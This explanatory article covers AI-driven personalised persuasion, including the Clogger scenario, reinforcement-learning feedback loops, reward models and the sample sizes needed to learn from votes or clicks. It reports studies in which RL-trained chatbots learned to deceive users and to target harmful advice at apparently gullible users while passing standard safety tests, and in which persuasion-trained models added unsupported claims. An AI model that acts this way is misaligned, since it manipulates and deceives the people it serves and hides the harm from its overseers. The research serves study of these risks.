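# Personalised persuasion with generative AI and reinforcement learning

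## What an automated, tailored persuasion campaign would be

Personalised persuasion with generative AI means using an AI system to write a different message for each person, with the aim of changing what that person believes, buys or votes for. Political campaigns have used data to sort voters since the early 2000s, and advertisers do the same with customers, but people had to write the messages, so there were never very many. A generative system removes that limit, and if it also learns from how people respond, the messages can improve over a campaign without anyone rewriting them.

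### The Clogger scenario

In *Here’s what it might look like if A.I. is deployed* (2023), political scientist Archon Fung and legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, both at Harvard, asked readers to imagine a machine called Clogger, "a political campaign in a black box". Clogger's only objective is to maximise its candidate's chance of winning.

Fung and Lessig were taking up a question from a US Senate hearing about two weeks earlier. Senator Josh Hawley had asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about language models that can predict how people will answer surveys, and whether organisations might use such predictions to fine-tune their approach to voters. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern" and spoke of one-on-one, interactive disinformation. Fung and Lessig supplied details that Altman had not given.

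Their machine, Clogger, has three parts. First, a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write messages and hold conversations, composes texts, emails and social media posts for each voter, perhaps with images and video. Second, reinforcement learning (RL) makes the messages more effective. RL is training by trial and error, in which the system tries an action, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Programs have learned this way to play Go and chess better than any human. In Clogger the actions are messages, and the ideal reward would be a vote. Ballots are secret, so a real system would have to learn from a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a click or a poll answer, and how fast it learned would depend on how many of those it could collect. Third, the system adapts each message to the voter's earlier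 replies and to what it has learned about changing other people's minds.

Suppose a voter ignores a text about crime, then answers one about rent with a complaint about a landlord. Any chatbot can open its next message with landlords without further training, because the LLM's input includes the earlier messages. RL pools that reply with thousands of others and changes what the system sends to everyone, including people it has never contacted. A campaign could have either kind of adjustment without the other.

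Clogger's single objective does not require its messages to be political or true. Fung and Lessig suggested that it might bury the other side's messages under sports and entertainment news, or time off-putting advertisements, such as those for incontinence products, to coincide with them. A false statement would count against the objective only if it lost votes. Because the system is a black box, nobody would know what strategies it was using. Fung and Lessig expected a rival campaign to feel compelled to buy a similar machine, which they called Dogger. They also thought that Clogger would depend on vast amounts of personal data, and that every piece withheld would weaken it.

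This scenario is a thought experiment, and the people who devised it measured nothing. Their wording was more careful than the scenario. They believed that automation could "dramatically" increase the scale of such campaigns and "potentially" their effectiveness.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes a consumer version, in which someone asks a companion chatbot what to have for dinner and it names a restaurant that pays for the mention. With Clogger's other parts, the chatbot would word the suggestion to suit the user and learn over the months which wordings lead to a booking. Bookings, unlike votes, leave a record, so the seller's system would have a much better reward to learn from than the campaign's. In May 2023, staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned companies about both ads customised to specific people and chatbot answers that steer users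 towards a product because of an undisclosed commercial relationship.

Tailoring, or personalisation, means changing a message according to information about the individual who will receive it. Microtargeting means using data about people to choose which message each small group or person receives. A campaign with six finished leaflets can microtarget by using a database to decide who gets which one, without tailoring any of them. *Microtargeting*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a form of online advertising that analyses personal data to identify people's interests and influence their actions, and it covers both goods and politics. Researchers use the term more loosely. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), for instance, uses "microtargeting" for the tailoring itself, so it is worth checking what a given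 study did to the message.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Philosophers have long drawn this distinction, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI systems.

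They define influence to include coercion (threats, for example) and exploitation as well as persuasion. Persuasion differs from the other two in that the target can, at least in theory, resist it. They divide persuasive AI output into two kinds. Rationally persuasive output provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one type of manipulation. A message can also manipulate without saying anything false, by playing on someone's emotions to push them into a decision.

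The word "likely" lets El-Sayed and colleagues classify a message without settling whether the machine intended anything. Philosophers dispute whether LLMs can have intentions, but an RL system can end up manipulating people without any. If the reward counts only changed minds, a misleading message earns the same score as an honest one that changes as many minds.

In practice the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Jones and Bergen point to the selective use of facts, which may not fall clearly into either kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

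Definitions of manipulation can disagree about a message from Clogger. Suppose every sentence in the message is true and relevant, and the system chose it because voters of this type tend to give way to it. On El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, this seems to count as rational persuasion, unless the selection of facts is so lopsided that it misrepresents the matter. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) instead emphasises covert optimisation for an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. By that test, the message is manipulative if it seems to come from a neutral assistant, but not if it carries the campaign's name, because the voter then knows what the sender is after.

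Not everyone agrees that manipulation has to be covert. El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation "often" operates covertly. This is a good reason to ask separately whether a system manipulated someone and whether that person noticed.

Manipulation can also fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes process harm, the attempt to get round someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage if the attempt succeeds and the person acts against their own interests. The paper measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Honest persuasion can also lead to harm. In another of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, someone follows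 good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to it. Counting manipulative tactics therefore doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, and people can change their minds without being manipulated.

### Three claims, and what would test them

Fung and Lessig's scenario combines three claims: that AI-written messages change minds, that tailoring and feedback make them change more, and that recipients do not notice. Any of these could be true without the others. A chatbot might persuade millions of people by giving them all the same facts. A tailored message might persuade better than a generic one even when readers can see that it is tailored. And a message that nobody recognises as persuasion may have no effect.

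To test whether AI text persuades, researchers need a randomised experiment that compares people who get the persuasive message with a control group who do not. Akbulut and colleagues' design is typical. Participants mark their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talk with a model for at least five turns or turn over a set of information cards, then state their final position. Researchers often report the difference between groups in percentage points (pp), which measure gaps between percentages or between positions on a 0 to 100 opinion scale. A rise from 40 to 43 is 3 pp. On an opinion scale, an average shift of 3 pp can mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way.

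How persuasive a chatbot appears depends on what the control group does instead. Akbulut and colleagues' information cards lean towards one side, just as the model does, so their comparison measures what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had their control group watch a video on an unrelated subject, and the same chatbot would probably look more persuasive in that comparison. They also showed some participants real campaign advertisements, since a campaign wants to know whether a chatbot works better than what it already has. Chen and colleagues criticise AI companies for relying on people's ratings of how persuasive a message is, which are poor evidence of whether it changes attitudes.

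A control group alone cannot show whether tailoring helps, because a tailored message may persuade for other reasons. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) therefore compared a control group with people who received one of three kinds of message: one written for their actual attributes, one written for the wrong attributes, or the model's best untailored message. Comparing messages written for the right and wrong attributes tests whether the match matters, but it can overstate the benefit of tailoring, since a message written for someone else may be less persuasive than an untailored one. A campaign should care about how tailored messages compare with the best untailored message.

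Researchers need to test the effect of feedback separately, ideally by comparing the same model before and after it has trained on people's responses. Theoretical analysis can show how much data such training would take under stated assumptions, but not whether people behave as assumed. Training experiments can show what sort of messages a given reward favours. If a program simulates the human in these experiments, the results are only as reliable as the simulation, a weakness that Akbulut and colleagues stress.

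People might not notice that the writer is a machine, that the message is tailored, or that the sender has a goal. Chen and colleagues ran one chatbot in two versions, one introducing itself as a human and the other as an AI, which tests whether knowing that the writer is a machine changes how persuasive it is. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) compared targeted and untargeted political ads with and without a warning popup, which tests whether knowing about the targeting changes how persuasive the ads are. Neither design measures whether people would notice the machine or the targeting unaided, because that requires leaving off the label and asking participants afterwards what they noticed.

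Whether people notice persuasion may also depend on how long the exchange lasts. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that persuasion over prolonged interactions can proceed in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps, which a ten-minute experiment cannot test.

A survey experiment also cannot show whether a message would reach anyone. Chen and colleagues use the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account, in which a voter must receive a message before they can accept it. Researchers can easily show a message to people they have recruited for a survey, while campaigns spend heavily to reach voters. Outside the laboratory, people also hear from the other side, and Bengio and colleagues add that being wrong has more serious consequences for them there. A field experiment, a randomised test on people in their ordinary lives, includes all these conditions, but researchers can usually observe less.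 In the United States, for example, public records show who voted but not whom they voted for.

An average across all users can also hide effects on the groups a campaign targets, as *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) points out. If a message moves its targets by 4 percentage points and they make up a twentieth of the electorate, the average moves by 0.2 points, which most studies would fail to detect.

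Companies have far more responses to learn from than academics do, and their data can show whether a system gets better at producing clicks or sales. But unless the system excludes a random group of customers, the data cannot show how many would have bought anyway. The problem is worse for real election campaigns, which have no control group. Their records can establish which tools a campaign used and what it paid for them, but not how people would have voted without them.

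## How a feedback loop would learn to persuade, and how much data it needs

A system like Clogger would repeatedly look up a person's profile, draft candidate messages, choose one to send, record the response, and update its estimates of what works. Researchers have built small versions of this loop for harmless purposes, such as getting people to walk more.

### One message, one response

Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, sent 54 people a motivational message every day for 28 days. To build a profile, participants rated how confident they felt about exercising, how readily they would join other people, and whether they were thinking more about gains or about avoiding losses. They also wrote a few lines about their day. An algorithm then chose one of four types of message: tracking your own activity, the benefits of exercise,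 the harms of inactivity, or comparison with other people. An LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the text. Participants rated the message from 1 to 5, and the algorithm used the rating to update its estimates.

The algorithm was a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler choosing among several can learn what each one pays only by playing it. In each round the algorithm receives a context (here, the profile), chooses one message and receives one reward. It is designed to maximise the total reward over all the rounds. Each reward shows only how the person responded to the message sent, not how they would have responded to the others, so the algorithm has to divide its attempts between the message that looks best so far and messages it has hardly tried.

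Song and colleagues handled this with Thompson sampling. For each type of message, the system keeps a range of plausible values for the rating it would get. It draws one value at random from each range and sends the type with the highest draw. A type with few ratings has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again. As ratings accumulate, the ranges narrow and the system settles on the type that scores best.

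Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the system to see which parts of the loop helped. Fixed templates received an average rating of 2.62 when the system picked the type at random and 2.76 when the bandit picked it. Messages written by the LLM averaged 3.79, whether the LLM or the bandit picked the type. The LLM's writing raised ratings by about a point, while the bandit's choices made no clear difference. The LLM's messages were also longer than the templates, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of the gap.

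The bandit's formula also limited what it could learn about individuals. It predicted each rating by adding one number for the person's context to another for the message type. The context added the same amount to all four types, so it could not change which type had the highest predicted rating. Such a system can find the best type on average, but to find the best type for each person it would need a term for each combination of trait and message type, and those terms take far more data to estimate.

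### Many messages, one delayed outcome

A bandit algorithm chooses each message for its immediate effect, without accounting for how it affects later messages. But a campaign's goal is the final outcome, and a message with no immediate effect may make a later one more persuasive. For example, a text that asks a voter about their rent doesn't itself persuade them, but they may reply with a complaint that a later message can use.

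The standard way to describe this is a Markov decision process. It has a state (everything the system knows at this point), a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. The system estimates the value of each action in each state:

value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best action in the next state

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0, the system counts only the immediate reward, as a bandit does. With γ near 1, it also credits the question about rent with the later rewards that question makes possible.

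In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) treat a conversation about donating to charity as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the conversation so far plus an estimate of the other person's personality, which the system revises at every turn. The actions are 27 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to logic or to the charity's credibility, and a conversation lasts at most ten turns. The reward depends on whether the person agrees to donate and how much, with a penalty if they later change their mind. Adding the penalty led to fewer retractions and slightly larger donations.

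Those donations were simulated. A second language model played the donor, and trained predictors supplied the rewards. The researchers used simulation because they had only 1,017 recorded conversations between real people, while a persuader who speaks five times can arrange 27 strategies in about 14 million different sequences. A system doesn't have to try every sequence, since it can treat similar states alike. But each real conversation yields only one final outcome, and the system has to work out which earlier messages contributed to it.

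### Scoring messages that nobody has sent

A bandit algorithm that chooses among four types of message can track the results of each. An LLM can write a new message for every recipient, so most of its messages have no past results. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a message would score.

Developers often train reward models on pairs of messages where one did better than the other. The model gives each message a score, and the gap between the two scores determines the predicted chance that the first beats the second:

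chance that the first wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

Two messages with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring message a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the messages that actually won are rated likely to win. The LLM can then be trained using the reward model, which scores each of the thousands of messages it writes without waiting for anyone to respond.

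Advertising researchers were doing much of this before ChatGPT. The earliest RL system for writing ads in Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang's survey, *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), dates from 2019 and used a model's prediction of the click rate as its reward. Another group built pairs of better and worse ads from live tests and trained its ad-writing model to tell them apart. Meta has since trained an ad-writing model on click data from its own platform.

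Pairs are harder to get for persuasion than for clicks. Once message A has changed someone's mind, nobody can find out how message B would have affected the same person. The pairs must instead compare different people or group averages, which makes them noisy. Asking readers which of two messages sounds more persuasive avoids this problem, but Chen and colleagues argued that such ratings are poor evidence of attitude change. Researchers have nevertheless trained a reward model on reported changes of opinion, and it appears in the conversation experiments below.

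A reward model is reliable only for messages like those it was trained on. RL searches for high scores, and some strange messages score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. If ads with a deadline did well in the training data, the LLM might end up putting three deadlines in every sentence. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

training score = predicted reward − β × drift

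Drift measures how much more likely the trained model is than the original to write a given message. A large β keeps the text normal but leaves little room to learn, while a small β lets the LLM exploit the reward model's mistakes. The penalty does little to prevent manipulation, because a message that flatters people or leaves out inconvenient facts adds hardly any drift if the original model already tends to write that way.

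### What tailoring can add

Even a perfect loop gains from tailoring only if different people need different messages. The gain is the average effect when everyone gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of the best single message:

gain = average over people of (effect of that person's best message) − average effect of the best single message

Suppose the electorate consists of two groups of equal size, and a campaign has two messages.

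| What the campaign sends | Effect on group 1 (pp) | Effect on group 2 (pp) | Average (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| B to everyone | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A to group 1, B to group 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| The same, with a third of each group misplaced | 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.0 |

The best single message moves people by 3.0 pp on average and perfect tailoring by 3.5 pp, so tailoring adds only 0.5 pp. If B moved group 2 by only 1 pp, A would be best for both groups and tailoring would add nothing, even though the groups would still differ in how easily A persuades them. A campaign could use that difference to decide whom to contact, but it would have no reason to vary the message.

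Putting someone in the wrong group lowers the effect on them by 2 points if they belong to group 1 and by 1 point if they belong to group 2. If the campaign misplaces a share *e* of each group, the average effect is 3.5 − 1.5*e*. When *e* is one third, the average is 3.0, the same as sending A to everyone. When *e* is higher, sending A to everyone works better. For any one person, B is the better choice only if they have more than a two-thirds chance of belonging to group 2.

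The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on what it is compared with. If the campaign sent A or B at random, the average effect would be 2.75, and tailoring would seem to add 0.75 points instead of 0.5. *Does Microtargeting Work* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) compared tailored ads with randomly chosen ones six days before the 2020 US presidential election. About 1,500 people each saw one of five real ads against Joe Biden, chosen at random. A model trained on their answers predicted how each ad would affect someone with given traits, and then chose ads for another 900 people.

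Choosing ads this way had no significant effect on the whole sample. Among 586 people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, it cut the share intending to vote for Biden by 7.1 percentage points compared with random ads. Jacobs-Harukawa attributed almost all of this effect to better matching and very little to showing the stronger ads more often. That analysis compared targeting with the same mix of ads assigned at random, not with showing everyone the best single ad. The first sample also served as the control group, so people were not randomly assigned to targeting, although the two samples looked similar. In a group of 586, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so an estimate that does is probably too large.

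### How accurate the profiles are

Campaigns and advertisers can buy profiles from data brokers, companies that infer people's traits from data such as their browsing. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) compared brokers' labels with what members of a survey panel had reported about themselves. On average, people labelled male were male 42.3% of the time, worse than a coin toss. When brokers labelled someone a man aged 25 to 54, they were right 24.4% of the time, whereas picking internet users at random would have been right about 26.5% of the time. Labels were less accurate in households with children, probably because several people share a device.

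Labels for interests were more accurate. They were correct for 87% of the people labelled as interested in sport, 82% for fitness and 73% for travel. Much of that accuracy comes from the interests being common, since about 67% of all Australians are interested in sport. By the two-thirds rule in the example, a campaign could act on these interest labels but not on the one for gender. Yet gender and age are among the traits that firms buy data on most. Neumann and Tucker's *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* presents figures showing that 76% of firms buy data on age and 61% on gender.

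Advertisers can also pay a platform to find the audience for them. In early 2016, Neumann and colleagues asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ads to men aged 25 to 54 in Australia. On average, 59% of the ads reached this group, more than twice the rate for random delivery. A campaign with an official register of voters, or a chatbot that can ask people about themselves, may have better information than these brokers had.

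It is unclear how many traits a campaign needs. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* compared tailored messages about energy-efficient light bulbs with the best uniform message. Tailoring lowered the predicted energy intensity of people's choices from 1.88 to 1.84 with twenty traits per person, but only from 1.87 to 1.86 with ten. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, by Ben Tappin and colleagues, found a different result for political messages. MIT professor David Rand told MIT News that targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several.

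### Why votes are a poor reward

Votes are secret, and people cast them only once, on election day, when it is too late for the system to update. Even if ballots were public and people voted every week, the effects of persuasion would be hard to detect because they are small.

Suppose a message raises a candidate's support from 50% to 50.5%, and a campaign tests it in a randomised experiment with two equal arms, one of them the control group. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. Together these require the true difference to be 2.80 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). A vote is either 0 or 100 for the candidate, so with support near 50% its standard deviation is 50 points. That gives:

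people per arm = 2 × (2.80 × 50 / 0.5)² ≈ 157,000

The experiment therefore needs about 314,000 people. Detecting an effect half as large, a quarter of a point, would take four times as many. In the worked example, message A beats message B by half a point and tailoring beats A by the same amount, so a campaign would need one test of this size to establish that A is the better single message and another to establish that tailoring beats A.

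Learning who responds to what takes even more data. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains why. An estimate of a message's average effect uses the whole sample. To compare its effects on men and women, a researcher has to estimate each from half the sample and subtract one from the other, which doubles the standard error. If the difference between men and women is also half the size of the average effect, the researcher needs 4², or 16, times as many people. The multiplier is smaller when the difference is larger relative to the average effect. Message A has an average effect of 3 points and a difference of 2 points between the groups, so estimating that difference would take nine times the sample.

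Selling, like campaigning, is hard to learn from data, even though companies can see who bought what. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online advertising experiments by large US retailers and financial firms. A typical campaign by one of the retailers cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person, but the standard deviation of sales between people was $75. An experiment with 200,000 customers would fail to detect that increase 74% of the time, and a reliable test needed around two million. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the typical estimate of the return had a margin of uncertainty more than 100 percentage points wide, enough to run from losing half the money to making a 50% profit.

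Larger datasets don't solve this if nobody randomised the ads. Advertisers show ads to people who are likely to buy anyway, and Lewis and Rao calculated that even modest targeting can produce a difference in sales far larger than the effect of the ad. A loop trained on such records would learn to find willing customers and would wrongly attribute their purchases to its messages. A bandit partly avoids this because it sends some messages at random, but to learn whether any message works better than none, it must also send some people nothing.

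### Clicks and other proxies

Since votes and profits are weak signals, a working system would learn from a proxy, such as clicks. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley) calls clicks the leading example of the new measures that online advertising made available. Clicks arrive within seconds and in large numbers, and each one can be traced to a specific message.

A click shows that a message got attention. Suppose one message infuriates a candidate's supporters and gets clicks from 5% of recipients, all of whom would have voted for the candidate anyway. Another calmly compares two tax plans, gets clicks from 1%, and wins over a few undecided readers. A system rewarded for clicks will send the first message to everyone and write more like it. Clicks and changed minds may go together across ordinary messages, but RL moves the system beyond those messages towards whatever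 raises clicks, so messages that get clicks without changing minds become more common as training continues.

In one system that Murakami and colleagues describe, the developers added a term to the reward to discourage phrases that the advertiser's page didn't support, such as "free shipping" or "official site". Without that term, significantly more of the ads contained false claims. Those phrases attract clicks, so the system used them even though nobody had instructed it to mislead customers.

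Proxies closer to the goal can also go wrong. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 video ads that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested in surveys. In 2020, pushier ads did more to improve people's opinion of the candidate, but they didn't reliably do more to change how people intended to vote. A system rewarded for favourability would have learned to be pushy for little or no benefit. Participants in the walking trial similarly liked the LLM's messages but showed no clear change in their motivation to exercise, although only 28 of them completed matching surveys before and after the month.

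### Surveys and conversations as richer feedback

Instead of relying on votes or clicks, a campaign can pay people to watch an ad and then ask how they would vote. The campaigns in Hewitt and colleagues' archive did this through a company called Swayable, with over 500,000 respondents in total. Such testing costs about $2.50 per person. The average ad moved stated vote choice by 2.3 pp in the 2018 races, 1.2 pp in the 2020 races below the presidential one, and 0.8 pp in the 2020 presidential race. These effects are larger than the half point in the calculation above, so a campaign needs fewer people to detect them. It can reduce the number further by also asking about voting intentions before the ad. If the earlier answers account for 80% of the variation in the later ones, detecting a half-point effect takes about 31,000 people per arm instead of 157,000.

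A campaign can also benefit from testing without being sure which ad is best. In the 2020 presidential race, the true effects of the ads had a standard deviation of about 0.3 pp. Suppose a campaign tests ten such ads on 10,000 people each and runs the winner, even if the differences aren't statistically significant. If the effects follow a bell curve, the winner will beat the average ad by about 0.24 pp, roughly half of what the campaign would gain if it knew every ad's true effect. Hewitt and colleagues' own simulations suggest that a campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing. For a $5 million campaign, they put the gain at about 15,000 votes.

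This is a strong reply to the claim that feedback is too scarce to be useful, but it applies mainly to finding one good message for everyone. To tailor messages, a campaign must also estimate differences between groups, which takes more data. The simulations also assume that ads which do better in surveys do better among real voters by the same proportion. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption, and an ad's strong immediate effect may fade faster than the effects of rival ads.

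What a system learns may not last, either. Hewitt and colleagues looked for features that made ads persuasive, such as tone, messenger, or use of facts, and found that what worked in one election often failed in the next, so a reward model trained on the last campaign could predict poorly in this one. The lessons are more likely to hold within a single election. When researchers tested policy ads again six months later, those that had done well the first time tended to do well again.

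A reply in a conversation can give more feedback than a click, which is a single yes or no. The reply can contain an objection, a worry, or the reason for a vote. That helps an LLM adapt its next message, but it doesn't show whether the person's vote has changed. Even explicit agreement is only a proxy for what someone will do. In the 1,017 recorded conversations that Zeng and colleagues used, some people agreed to donate but gave nothing, and others donated without having agreed.

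## What models learn when training rewards persuasion

Real people respond slowly and cost money, so most researchers who train models to persuade have another language model play the voter, customer or user. This simulated listener can answer as many messages as the training requires. Its reactions set the reward, so training can exploit quirks in the listener that people don't share, just as it can exploit flaws in a reward model.

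### Rewarding users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small Meta chatbot model, to earn more thumbs-up ratings and fewer thumbs-down. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers tried four settings: therapy chats, ticket booking, questions about whether to try something harmful, and questions about politics.

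The model behaved almost entirely well at first, but within a few rounds of training it behaved badly in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement. When the booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had gone through, or asked whether they were sure about the trip. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Google's larger Gemma-2 models also became much more harmful with the same training.

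At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only a small share did, as little as 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from background information supplied with each conversation, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful answers and gave everyone else proper advice. The result held even when the background did not describe anyone as gullible.

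The model learned to tailor its answers without being asked to, because the researchers had set up the two groups to reward opposite answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn through RL to respond to such a difference if the conversation contains some sign of it, but it doesn't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues think a small minority plausibly would, and in their results a small minority was enough for the model to learn this behaviour.

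Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model scored about the same as before training on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about completed bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

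Users can give a chatbot a thumbs-up without having changed their minds. In the setting closest to persuasion, undecided simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, and training greatly increased the share who went ahead. The researchers concede that this setting was unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice then had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, which might have produced the gradual manipulation that El-Sayed and colleagues worry about. However, training became unstable, and the model was not significantly more harmful than after training on one or two steps.

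### Rewarding sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over an audience. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a similar model from Alibaba, wrote sales pitches for electronics, speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 people, who each chose between two texts. Training made the models more likely to write the kind of text that most of the audience chose. El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on new products, candidates and stories, and had a larger model, GPT-4o, check the texts for problems.

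They report in their summary that sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The candidates' vote share rose by 4.9%, while disinformation rose by 22.3% and populist language by 12.5%. Social media posts drew 7.5% more engagement, but disinformation in them rose by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. The sales and election figures combine results from different training runs, and the increases in harm are relative to starting rates that were mostly low. The table gives the underlying rates for one training method, in which the models also learned from the audience's stated reasons.

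| Setting | Share of texts (%) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Preferred to the untrained model's | 50.0 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 55.9 |
| Sales | Misrepresent the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Preferred to the untrained model's | 50.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 54.9 |
| Elections | Contain unsupported figures | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections | Use populist language | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
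| Social media | Preferred to the untrained model's | 50.0 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| Social media | Contain unsupported figures | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media | Encourage unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

El and Zou use "disinformation" to mean any figure that does not appear in the source material. For example, one trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In sales, another said a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The models did this despite instructions to stay faithful to the source.

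Deception explains little of the success in sales. After training, the win rate of Llama's pitches rose by 5.9 percentage points, while the share that misrepresented the product rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, these pitches would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. Qwen's social media posts are more worrying, because the share with unsupported figures rose by 3.1 points as the win rate rose by 7.5. But Llama's posts also won more often after training, even though they contained fewer unsupported figures.

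The results also depended on who was in the audience, though the findings on populism and misrepresentation were more robust than the others. The main experiment used short character biographies, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced these with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and type of area, populist language still rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Unsupported figures in election speeches showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

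All 20 members of the audience saw the same two texts, so none of these messages was tailored. The experiment tests how feedback affects a mass message.

### Rewarding a change of mind in conversation

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, started from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about influencing a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that a tax plan would help her, and will support it if that chance reaches 50%. If the campaign commissions a study that always gets the answer right, she supports the plan 30% of the time. The campaign could instead commission a cruder study, one that always comes out positive if the plan would help her and comes out positive three times in seven if it wouldn't. The study is then positive 60% of the time, and a positive result means a 50% chance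 that the plan helps:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

She now supports the plan 60% of the time, although she knows how the study works and nobody has lied to her. This strategy is limited because her beliefs after the study must average out to what she believed before: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

Cheng and You used the theory to design their training, though they acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational listeners. They rewarded a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, according to how far its arguments moved a larger Llama model towards a claim on a seven-point scale. Training raised the average movement from 0.21 to 0.38 points over three rounds of argument, but only from −0.01 to 0.03 with a single message. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model with no such training, moved the same listener by 1.27 points.

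The choice of listener mattered more than the training. The untrained small model moved Llama by 0.21 points and Mistral-7B by 1.34. Training raised the shift in Mistral-7B to as much as 1.67 points. Cheng and You also classified the models' strategies, which were mostly evidence, credibility and the impact of the proposal. They didn't report whether the models' claims were true.

A final opinion doesn't show which message in a conversation helped. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, dealt with this by questioning the simulated listener after every turn. They made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the listener whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. They read off the probabilities that the listener gave to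 "yes" and "no", and then discarded the copy:

belief = average over the three questions of (probability of "yes" − probability of "no")

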